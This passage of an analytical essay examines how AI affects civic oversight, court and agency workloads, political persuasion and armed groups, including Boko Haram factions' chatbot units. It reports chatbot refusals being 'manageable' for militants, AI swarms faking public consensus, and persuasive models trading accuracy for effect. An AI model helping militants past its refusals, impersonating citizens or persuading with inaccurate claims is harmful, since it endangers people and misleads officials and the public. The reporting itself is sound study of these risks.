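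A similar project found activity at sea that was mostly missing from public records. Large ships often broadcast their position by radio to avoid collisions, and anyone can follow these signals online. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared 53 billion of these positions with radar images taken between 2017 and 2021. The radar works at night and through cloud. Neural networks found the vessels, estimated their length and separated fishing boats from other ships with more than 90% accuracy.

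Radar images showed that between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking data, compared with 21–30% of other vessels. The tracking data alone suggested that Europe and Asia did about the same amount of fishing, but the radar images showed that Asia had 70% of the fishing vessels. The images also showed an average of more than five untracked fishing vessels a week in the Galápagos Marine Reserve.

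Untracked vessels are not necessarily breaking the law. Many countries don't require smaller vessels to broadcast their positions, and satellites receive the signals poorly in some crowded waters. The radar also missed up to 30% of vessels around 25 meters long. The map is most useful for showing a coast guard or a reporter where to look, but someone still has to go there to find out whose boat it is.

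### Getting someone to act

The best-documented attempt to go from detection to punishment comes from Brazil. The Brazilian Congress reimburses its members for meals, fuel and travel. IDB's *Serenata de Amor* counts 169,241 claims in 2015. In 2016, three friends behind the project Operação Serenata de Amor raised money from 1,286 donors to build Rosie, a program that looks for suspicious claims. *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption* (Odilla and Veloso, 2024) followed the project through interviews and its online discussions.

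In January 2017, after Rosie had flagged thousands of claims, volunteers spent five days checking them by hand. They sent the lower house 587 formal requests questioning 971 claims. The requests overloaded a small department, which replied with standard letters telling the group to ask the politicians directly. The volunteers received 62 answers.

They then turned to the federal audit court and prosecutors, and learned that the damage had to exceed 10,000 or 76,000 reais, depending on the case, to justify an official procedure. One deputy had claimed 727 reais for 13 meals in a single day, far below either threshold. In the World Bank's *Rosie the Robot*, two of the project's leaders put the cost of taking a politician to court at over $15,000. AI had reduced the cost of finding small abuses but not of prosecuting them. *Unlocking AI's potential in anti-corruption* (2025), from U4, an anti-corruption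 research center in Norway, also attributes the lack of cases to Rosie's evidence, which was often too thin for prosecutors.

As a fallback, the project had Rosie post suspicious expense claims on Twitter with the politicians' names. Some politicians paid money back. Rosie's creators considered public pressure more effective than the courts, but Odilla and Veloso found that the pressure faded. Twitter's rules stopped Rosie from tagging politicians, the posts drew little response, and by July 2021 monthly donations covered only 62% of what the project needed. Rosie stopped posting in November 2022, and few followers noticed.

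A separate Brazilian group founded in 2013, Operação Política Supervisionada (OPS), got better results with less automation. Its founder deliberately left work for volunteers, who visited the addresses of companies that politicians had hired. OPS reported its larger investigations to the authorities and to national television. It calculates that politicians have repaid 6.22 million reais because of its audits, and one politician went to jail.

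Randomized studies from before today's AI also suggest that official punishment matters more than citizens' scrutiny alone. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken compared reported spending on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia with engineers' estimates of what the roads had cost. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced the share of money missing by eight percentage points, while encouraging villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average. In Brazil, where a lottery chose which municipalities to audit, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%, mostly because officials came to expect legal or other consequences beyond losing votes.

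A monitoring group will probably achieve more if its findings reach an office that can investigate and punish. Brazil's federal auditors have a program, Alice, which warns them about suspicious tenders before the government makes a final decision. U4 cites a study in which Alice reduced losses in audited cases by 30%. Even official findings can fail to lead to action, as in the tax-fraud test that Bullock and colleagues cite.

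Public exposure sometimes makes a government act quickly. In the Philippines, investigators confirmed that 421 of roughly 8,000 flood-control projects did not exist, and the scandal led the government to cut 255 billion pesos ($4.4 billion) of projects from the proposed 2026 budget, according to BusinessWorld. President Marcos credited complaints that citizens had sent through a government website (Esguerra 2025, *PBBM*), so the case is not evidence that AI monitoring works. The cut was also a crude remedy, because it left no flood-control funding for people whose streets still flood.

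The results are harder to see in the Amazon. Peruvian authorities destroyed mining equipment in the Tambopata reserve in February 2026, and Brazil and Colombia ran two joint operations against miners in 2025, but there is no evidence that the website prompted them. Reuters' *Illegal miners extract billions in Amazon gold despite Brazil crackdown, Greenpeace finds* (2026) reports that illegal mining continues on a huge scale. The price of gold rose by more than 50% in 2025, and a high enough price can make mining worth the risk even when it is harder to hide.

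### How states respond to being watched

Governments can keep spending out of public records. Jack Poulson, who writes about military technology, reports that a type of agreement the Pentagon favors for AI work is exempt from disclosure in the main US spending database. Published data can also be incomplete. The Philippine research group IBON found that the official flood-control website listed projects worth 540 billion pesos, less than a third of the 1.7 trillion spent between 2018 and 2025. An AI model that searched the whole website would miss most of this spending, and its results would not show that anything was missing.

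Officials might also try to hide an embarrassing contract among millions of irrelevant pages. AI makes this less effective, since a newsroom can now use it to search 3 million pages. But an agency could also use AI to produce huge numbers of plausible reports and justifications, and a reporter would have to check them against evidence from outside the agency's files.

Other governments target the people who monitor them. In January 2026, US agents investigating a Pentagon leak searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson and took two laptops, a phone and a watch, according to Space War. They told her that the investigation focused on someone else, but the seizure could still expose other sources. Members of the Serenata team kept their passports at hand and memorized escape routes. OPS volunteers thought the danger was greatest in small towns, where a local official may know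 who is asking questions.

AI may help both journalists and the governments they investigate. CNTI describes Venezuelan journalists who present the news through AI avatars to hide their identities. Russia's security service, the FSB, commissioned an AI assistant that would combine media monitoring with the agency's restricted databases on people and events. The contractor never delivered a working system, according to leaked documents cited in *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026). A working system could help officers find out who was behind an investigation before it was published.

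### Citizens as arms inspectors

Some arms-control experts want citizens to help check whether governments keep their treaties, an idea called societal verification. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed it for nuclear disarmament and wanted citizens to have a legal right to report violations to an international body. In a reply published alongside Chan's essay, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution lists societal verification of leading scientists' work among the promising ideas for controlling dangerous biology and AI. His reason is that laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than traditional weapons because they lack a large, distinctive physical footprint.

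Satellites already let outsiders watch large objects in a closed country. Paolo and colleagues found that the world's densest fishing between 2017 and 2019 was off the western side of the Korean Peninsula, and that activity there fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. Missile silos are also visible from above, but a laboratory that makes a vaccine may look just like one that makes a weapon. To tell them apart, citizens would have to rely on less direct clues, such as scientists who suddenly stop publishing or a laboratory's unusual purchases.

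False alarms would then be a much worse problem than with contracts. Suppose ten of a country's 100,000 biologists work on a secret weapon. The detector from the earlier example would flag nine of them along with 2,000 innocent biologists, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. Treaty inspectors might still be able to use the flags to decide which laboratories to ask about, but publishing the names would be reckless.

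A scientist working inside a laboratory could give much better evidence of a treaty violation than any pattern in public data. But a scientist who reports a violation in a dictatorship may go to prison for treason, while one in a democracy has at least some chance of legal protection. Monitoring by citizens would therefore tend to reveal more about open countries than closed ones, and governments might refuse to rely on it for a treaty that binds both.

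## Does AI give advocates more influence, or overwhelm public institutions?

Citizens who find a problem in public records still have to get an official to fix it. They might write to the council, answer a consultation, sign a petition or sue. Officials often treat the effort behind a message as a sign of how much the sender cares, so a personal letter counts for more than a form letter, and a lawsuit counts for more than both. AI makes all of these easier and cheaper. People who could never afford a lawyer or a lobbyist can now argue their case well, but officials learn less from the number of messages and lawsuits they receive.

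### What a letter tells an official

Suppose a council plans to close the library in a town of 10,000 adults. A decent objection takes three hours to write, and 50 people write one. The council doesn't know what everyone else thinks, but it knows that these 50 care enough to spend three hours objecting. If a chatbot cuts the time to three minutes, perhaps 2,000 people object. The council then knows that many people mind at least a little, but it can no longer tell which 50 mind a lot.

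In general, people write when being heard is worth more to them than the trouble of writing. If *N* people live in the town, writing costs each of them *c*, and *F*(*c*) is the share for whom being heard is worth *c* or less, then

number of letters = *N* × (1 − *F*(*c*)).

Each letter shows only that its sender thought being heard was worth the effort of writing. As that effort approaches zero, nearly everyone with an opinion writes, and a letter shows almost nothing about how strongly its sender holds that opinion.

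Writing to public institutions has always taken some people more effort than others. A retired lawyer might write an objection in 20 minutes, while a care worker with little English might need a whole weekend. Before AI, the number of letters therefore reflected people's education and free time as well as how strongly they felt. AI removes some of that bias.

All this holds only if each letter comes from a different person. If one lobbyist can send 2,000 different letters under 2,000 names, the council can't even tell from the count how many people care a little.

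In a 2020 experiment published in 2023, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether US state legislators respond differently to letters from people and from AI. According to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, undergraduates wrote left- and right-leaning letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and the researchers used these to train GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, to write more. They sent the letters to more than 7,000 legislators. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* gives the total as 32,000 emails, while nhac.vn's *How AI Threatens Democracy*, an essay by the two researchers, gives about 35,000.

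Response rates for the AI-written and human-written letters differed by only 2% overall, and did not differ at all on three of the issues. Legislators' offices had little reason to suspect AI in 2020 and may be more suspicious now, but today's models also write far better than GPT-3. A reply is a weak measure of influence, since an office can answer a letter without changing anyone's vote. Kreps and Kriner worry that someone could use AI to invent "constituent sentiment" on any side of an issue.

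Offices that stop trusting email might pay more attention to things AI can't do for people, such as attending a public meeting. That would favor people who have free evenings and no small children to look after.

### How much more are institutions receiving?

Fake public comments are older than generative AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that produced 8.5 million, many in the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old college student submitted another 7.7 million in support of net neutrality, under invented names. Many of the fakes repeated the same phrases, which helped analysts find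 them, but a language model could now word every comment differently.

The broadest survey of what has happened since is *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, by Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026; this is Lewis Hammond, not the Samuel Hammond of *AI and Leviathan*). They used language models to help review 2,288 services in 12 countries, and kept 84 cases in which officials or a credible outside source blamed AI for a surge. Officials did so in 58 of them. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters in German social court cases ran to more than 4,000 pages.

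Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these surges. They included only cases in which someone had already blamed AI, only 25 cases have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

In Britain, too, length seems to be a bigger problem than numbers. According to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's reporting, Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak. Local government lawyers say that most complaints have become ten times longer. The complaints concern social care, parking fines and planning applications, and some cite foreign court cases that have no force in Britain. A caseworker in one MP's office estimated that half of its emails involved AI. The lawyers' and caseworker's accounts are impressions from overworked staff, but they agree with what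 officials elsewhere report. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a growing "wave" of such comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, roughly 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. Self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before AI to 41,490, and nearly all of the increase came from people bringing cases rather than defending them.

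The pattern fits an AI explanation fairly well. All but six states exceeded their previous record, which makes a local cause unlikely. The growth was in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is setting out the facts in a standard form. It was almost absent from patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, an AI detector flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. But Shah and Levy call their study descriptive because everyone got access to the models at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

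The evidence from AI detectors is the weakest. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on filings with invented citations, where they could be confident that someone had used AI. They found signs of AI in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026, compared with almost none in 2022.

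Other increases have a much weaker link to AI. The Federal Court of Australia assigned 861 self-represented proceedings to judges in 2025–26, up from 477 a year earlier, but EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures do not connect the rise to AI. Civil cases in US state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mostly because of contract disputes. According to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, court administrators don't know whether AI was responsible. AI probably wasn't the main cause, since the share of federal cases with self-represented litigants had not yet begun to rise.

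### Are the new filings worth having?

Lawyers filed about as many federal cases as before, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would otherwise not have sued. Some, however, may have used a chatbot in place of a lawyer, while lawyers took on other clients instead.

Easier access to the courts does not necessarily improve a claimant's chance of winning. Shah and Levy see little change in the quality of self-represented cases, judging by how courts disposed of them, and people without lawyers have always done worse than those with them. In Germany, claimants now challenge benefit refusals more often, but there is no evidence that their success rate has risen. If the success rate stays the same while the number of claimants nearly doubles, though, nearly twice as many people win. Some of them will have had valid claims that they could not previously afford to bring.

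AI can also harm the people who use it to prepare court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has counted more than 1,200 instances of courts penalizing people for AI errors, about 800 of them in the United States. The largest penalty may be the $109,700 that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). People without legal training are less likely than lawyers to notice an invented precedent before a judge does.

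### A denial-of-service attack on government

Samuel Hammond compares AI's effect on courts and regulators to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so many requests that ordinary visitors can't get through. The comparison is useful because an office that is already busy can slow down suddenly.

Suppose an office can answer 10 requests a week and receives 8, with random variation in when they arrive and how long each one takes. In the standard model of a single queue, the average time from arrival to answer is

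1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) = 1 ÷ (10 − 8) = half a week.

If arrivals rise by 19%, from 8 to 9.5 a week, the average wait becomes two weeks. If arrivals stay at 8 but each request takes a fifth longer to read, capacity falls to 8.3 a week and the average wait becomes three weeks. Longer requests can therefore cause as much delay as additional ones.

The comparison is less accurate about who is responsible. A website under attack can block the attacker, but most people in Schmitz and colleagues' cases were acting in good faith, and answering them is the office's job. US federal courts cannot simply refuse to hear new cases. In *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*, Mach (2026) reports that Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal nevertheless gave litigants this warning. Other litigants wait longer when judges spend time on irrelevant filings.

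So far, the federal courts have not slowed down. The share of self-represented cases that finish within 180 days is about the same as before the pandemic. But by the second quarter of 2025, these cases were generating 158% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) per court in their first 180 days than the pre-AI average. Court staff may be working harder, or each document may be getting less attention. Schmitz and colleagues also describe the effects to date as moderate and think governments can prevent an operational collapse, mainly by making it harder to apply.

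### Can AI change the public's mind?

Advocates also try to persuade the public, who can then pressure officials. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 AI models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

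Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked much better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The most relevant test for small groups used a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on a laptop. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 to 9 points when a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, which made it as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. But the researchers trained the second model, itself a version of GPT-4o, on more than 56,000 conversations, which is more data than most residents' associations could collect.

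In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, which takes more commitment than agreeing with a statement in a survey. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, conversations with AI averaging seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was strongest among people who already supported the cause.

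A campaign could therefore collect many more signatures without any change in public opinion. Every signature would be genuine, but an official who compared the petition with one from ten years ago would overestimate how much public support had grown.

AI can also outperform professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and with elite debaters, who had time to research the issues and could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

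AI's main advantage over the debaters seems to have been speed. When the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Persuasion correlated closely with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, true or false, and participants were largely unable to tell when claims were inaccurate. Among people who answered a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

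The signatures and donations were real, but they came from people researchers had paid to hold a conversation. A campaign has to persuade strangers to talk for free. If 1 in 100 of the people it contacts agrees, a 12-point effect on those who talk raises average support among everyone contacted by just 0.12 points. Kreps and Kriner's experiment is closer to ordinary politics because the legislators were reading their mail, but it measured replies rather than persuasion.

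Cheap AI-generated persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one, unless the rich one buys more of it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the best models could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to them, because the companies can decide which positions their models will generate arguments for.

### Invented publics

A campaign might also invent supporters instead of persuading real people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that swarms of AI agents could coordinate on their own, join online communities and fake a consensus. Earlier bot networks mostly repeated prepared messages, but these agents could answer questions, adapt to each community and keep up distinct personalities for months.

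A small swarm can mislead a small community. If 200 people on a local forum are evenly split over a new road, and 40 fake residents join and all oppose it, 58% of the forum will appear to be against the road. Some real residents may then change their minds, or stop posting because they think they have lost, and a councilor who reads the forum will see a false majority against the road.

Parts of this are already happening. In the 2017 net neutrality comments, one student impersonated millions of people without advanced AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public. A few of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected involved organized campaigns, which submitted information requests or voter registration challenges in bulk. But in almost all of them, AI only wrote the text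 and people did the rest by hand.

The full scenario, in which autonomous agents infiltrate communities and change what a government does, is still a forecast. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful swarm of agents would look like an ordinary group of citizens.

### What the remedies cost real petitioners

The quickest response is to make it harder to apply, which governments did in 14 of Schmitz and colleagues' 84 cases. Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a consultation from certain internet addresses. A £20 fee would cost someone submitting 10,000 fake comments £200,000. It would also keep out some tenants who have one real complaint and no money to spare, while a wealthy company might be willing to pay the £200,000. A word limit is less of a burden on applicants and deals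 directly with length, though someone with a complicated case may need the extra pages. A narrower reform in the Netherlands, where people had flooded officials with objections to property valuations, stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain requests but left homeowners free to object.

Identity checks would make it harder for one person to pose as thousands. A proof of personhood is a credential showing that its holder is a real person who has not already registered, ideally without revealing who they are. An agency could then accept one comment per person and still allow anonymity. But people without documents or a smartphone may be left out. Dissidents may also doubt that they would stay anonymous, especially if the government they want to criticize issues the credential. The credential also would not make a submission a sign of effort again, because a real person could still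 submit a 200-page complaint written by a chatbot or sell the use of their credential.

To measure public opinion, officials could survey a random sample of residents instead of counting letters. A sample of 1,000 estimates the share who support a policy to within about three percentage points, and a lobbyist can't change the result by sending more mail. Sampling the letters would not work, because if most of them are fake, most of the sample will be too. Officials could also miss important facts. If only one of 100,000 letters mentions a gas pipe under a building site, officials who read a random 1,000 have a 1% chance of seeing it.

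AI could help officials read everything they receive. In a quarter of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, agencies responded by introducing AI tools, and Wiltshire Council in England is considering AI to summarize long emails and draft first replies. Eichler's *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (2026) reports that the British government has also introduced two tools to speed up planning applications. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments in which AI raised constituents' trust by making legislators' replies more personal and responsive. But an AI summary may group a petitioner's unusual complaint with a thousand ordinary ones and omit the detail that made it important.

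Software can find invented court cases by looking them up in a database, as Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains, but it needs the text of the judgment to check whether a real case supports the argument. Courts could offer the database check to litigants before they file, which would save both courts and litigants some trouble. Rejecting every filing that looks AI-generated would be much worse. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the work of non-native English speakers, so such a filter would wrongly exclude some of the people with the most to gain from help with writing.

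Other tools look for agreement between opposing groups. On the social network X, volunteers write corrections called Community Notes and rate one another's work. The software estimates each rating as

baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + match between the rater's and the note's viewpoints.

A note appears publicly only if its helpfulness score is high after the software adjusts for raters' viewpoints. If a thousand fake accounts all took one side, the software would mostly attribute their ratings to viewpoint, although an attacker could try to build up accounts on both sides. An agency could rank public comments in the same way. This would disadvantage minorities with valid complaints that matter little to anyone else, because they may never get support from the other side.

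Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, helps small groups write a joint statement. Each person gives an opinion, and a language model drafts several statements that might win wide support. A second model predicts how each member would rank them. The group then criticizes the winning draft, and the AI revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups became less divided.

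If officials choose participants at random, as they do for a citizens' assembly, an AI swarm can't simply join in. But participants have to give up their time, and everyone else has to accept that the participants will speak for them. The method also suits only shared questions, such as whether to build a road. It doesn't help someone appealing against a benefit refusal, who needs an official to read their case.

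## How does AI change what armed groups can organize?

Armed groups have to recruit, train, pay and direct people while hiding them from the police and the army, which makes even routine management dangerous. AI can do some of the work that once took them more people, but using it can also leave the authorities a record of that work.

### The terrorist's dilemma

In *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro used case studies and terrorist groups' internal documents to study how leaders control their members, and whether their methods help governments find the groups. Suppose a leader orders a pause in bombing during peace talks. If the cells rarely communicate with anyone, police who arrest one cell learn little about the others, but a cell that misses the order may wreck the talks. The leader can enforce the pause by having every cell report weekly, but police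 who intercept the reports may then find all the cells.

Leaders of armed groups need close control over their members partly because recruits are unreliable. According to Boing Boing's (2013) summary of an article by Shapiro, the people who join such groups are undisciplined and passionate, so leaders from the IRA to al-Qaeda kept detailed records of pay, plans and spending. Because of those records, the organization often falls apart when a leader is captured. But without close supervision, members carry out overlapping attacks that defeat the group's own purposes.

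In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to a cell in Yemen to complain that its accounts were vague and undated. The complaint became public because, after the Taliban fled Kabul in 2001, an American reporter there bought the computer that contained it.

The same trade-off is visible today around Lake Chad. Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency that began in northeastern Nigeria nearly two decades ago, has split into two rival factions. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to Islamic State's global network, is more disciplined than the other faction, usually known as JAS, which has a looser structure. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports research by the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, which found that ISWAP bans local SIM cards on its bases and restricts smartphones among its fighters. That protects the bases but makes it harder for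 fighters to talk to one another. ISWAP also pays fighters for handing in captured weapons, which would be hard to do fairly without keeping accounts.

### What AI could save, and what it could expose

Each extra member of an armed group might expose it by talking, making a mistake or becoming an informer. Suppose each of a group's 30 members has a 2% chance of exposing it in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance that nobody exposes the group that year is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If AI does the work of 20 members, such as translators and researchers, and only ten remain, that chance rises to about 82%.

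But the AI may expose the group too. If *p* is each member's chance of exposing the group, *k* is the number of members that AI replaces, and *q* is the chance that using AI exposes the group, then using AI makes the group safer only if

*q* < 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With these invented numbers, the limit is about 33%. The formula leaves out how much each exposure reveals. A courier may know one address, while a year of conversations with a chatbot might show what the whole group was planning.

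AI could also make several other tasks easier for armed groups. Extremist groups used to need translators and media staff to reach people in other countries, but a chatbot can now do much of that work. It can also answer a beginner's technical questions at any hour, compare plans or draft training material. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the US think tank CSIS, argues that one of AI's greatest benefits to terrorists is letting less-trained people do things that once required experts. Byman and Subrahmanian add that advanced operations still depend on trust, money, security and real-world experience, which AI does not supply.

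Armed groups also have less reason to try new tools when their old ones work well. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS. A group that tries something new may waste scarce money, and testing it gives the police more chances to notice. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect most groups to adopt ordinary commercial products slowly, and they expect the effects to build up gradually rather than transform terrorism.

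A group that uses a commercial chatbot depends on a company that can store the group's conversations, report them or close its account. The group's phones and laptops may also hold copies. Prosecutors already use such evidence. In May 2026, Indian investigators reportedly said in a charge sheet that the main suspect in a 2025 bombing in Delhi had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a weapon. The case shows that a chatbot can be useful to a bomber and that investigators can later discover how it was used.

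An armed group could avoid depending on an AI company by running a small open-weight model on its own computer, but the model would be less capable, and the army could still capture the computer. Remote groups that use a commercial service also depend on an internet connection. ISWAP uses satellite internet to get around government telecom shutdowns, and ISS wants governments to work with satellite companies to track devices that end up in conflict zones.

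### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence of an armed group using AI comes from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a report that Antonia Juelich published through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy in July 2026. It draws on 57 face-to-face interviews in northeastern Nigeria with 27 former members of both Boko Haram factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. Juelich had worked on the case for almost a decade, but said in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews still required a lot of trust building.

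The former members named six products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said that the factions used AI before attacks to identify captured military hardware, repair weapons and improve explosives, during operations to ask about changes of tactics, and afterwards to review what had gone wrong. Fighters also asked about their motorcycles, which is what the headline of eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* refers to.

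Both factions had set up AI units that worked behind the front line. These units asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders, trained other users and managed accounts and paid subscriptions. Islamic State-linked contacts outside Nigeria helped them. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or a member of the AI unit, who sent back an answer.

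This is roughly what Shapiro's argument would predict. Chatbots could have given every fighter advice outside the commander's control. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), leaders instead limited AI to trusted, trained operators to keep oversight. The restriction also leaves the army fewer devices to capture or trace, but each one probably contains more information. HSToday notes that the units' skill is less easily lost than one member's knowledge, though it is concentrated in a few people whose capture would hurt the group.

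The factions learned some of this from human trainers. Former ISWAP members described repeated in-person training by foreign operatives between 2023 and 2025. The trainers brought laptops, set up accounts, taught commanders how to question the models and helped them afterwards. Around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory attended one session. JAS received training from different jihadist contacts. Juelich believes that knowledge of AI is spreading by the same routes that weapons and drone skills did earlier.

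A hunted organization would prefer not to gather 50 leaders in one place, since it could lose most of its commanders to one informer or airstrike. If ISWAP took that risk, its leaders must have thought AI justified it or had other business to discuss there. Either way, the group needed an existing international network to get much out of a commercial product, and a few friends with a chatbot subscription would not have had the same help.

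Chatbots sometimes refused sensitive requests, but the former members said the refusals were manageable. Some of them also said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, although the group reportedly used AI for conventional fighting.

### What the interviews can prove

Several former members said that AI had made them more effective. One said that AI's advice had led to more powerful explosions. Another recalled sending 200 fighters on an operation in which 60 died, and learning with AI's help that it sometimes makes more sense to send 20. However, according to HSToday, the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. It also does not measure any effect on casualties.

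The story of the 200 fighters shows why this would be hard to measure. The group had lost 30% of its force, so its commander could have seen without a chatbot that something went wrong. After losses that heavy, the next operation would probably have gone better anyway. Foreign trainers were visiting in the same period and may have given tactical advice, and ISWAP was also acquiring drones. AI might have suggested the smaller teams or confirmed what someone already thought.

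Advice also doesn't replace practice. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died while practicing a maneuver that AI had recommended, and that eight managed it. The group may eventually have gained a new skill, but counting only the successful attack would leave out those deaths.

A better test would compare units whose commanders had attended the training with units whose commanders had not. Suppose, to invent some figures, that losses fell from 30% to 15% of fighters in the trained units and from 30% to 20% in the others. The training could then account for only 5 points of the trained units' 15-point drop. Those 5 points would include the effect of anything else the trainers taught besides AI, and part of the difference might exist because leaders sent their best commanders to the training.

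The timing of the interviews adds more uncertainty. Juelich carried them out in summer 2025 and early 2026 (*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026), so someone who left in 2024 was remembering events from at least several months earlier, and possibly years. Chatbots had become much more familiar by then, and a person might credit AI with an answer that came from a trainer or an ordinary web search. People who left in 2024 also could not have seen the 2025 training sessions themselves.

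People who leave an armed group may differ from those who stay. Some may exaggerate what they know to seem useful to the authorities, while others may blame a machine or a foreigner for decisions they helped make. Commanders and technical specialists were well placed to know about the AI units, but interviewing mostly them could make AI seem more central than it was to ordinary fighters. The 57 interviews also came from only 27 people, several of whom may have described the same event, so they are not 57 independent accounts.

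There are also good reasons to believe the main account. The two factions are rivals, so their former members are unlikely to have agreed on a story, yet both described specialist units and outside training. Some details, such as the 18 deaths, are embarrassing to the group. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews fit his research. The study is therefore strong evidence that both factions used AI and organized people around it, but much weaker evidence that they killed more people as a result.

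In the study's interviews, people ask chatbots questions and commanders decide what to do with the answers. Some accounts of the study claim more than this. Small Wars Journal, for example, concludes that AI is "automating" terrorist groups' planning and decision-making.

### Why other studies report less

ISS published Taiwo Adebayo's research on ISWAP in November 2026, four months after the Cambridge report. Adebayo also interviewed former fighters, along with people in the security services, and found a resilient organization with satellite communications, drones and its own weapons workshops. But Adebayo called evidence that the group used frontier AI as operational infrastructure "unconfirmed".

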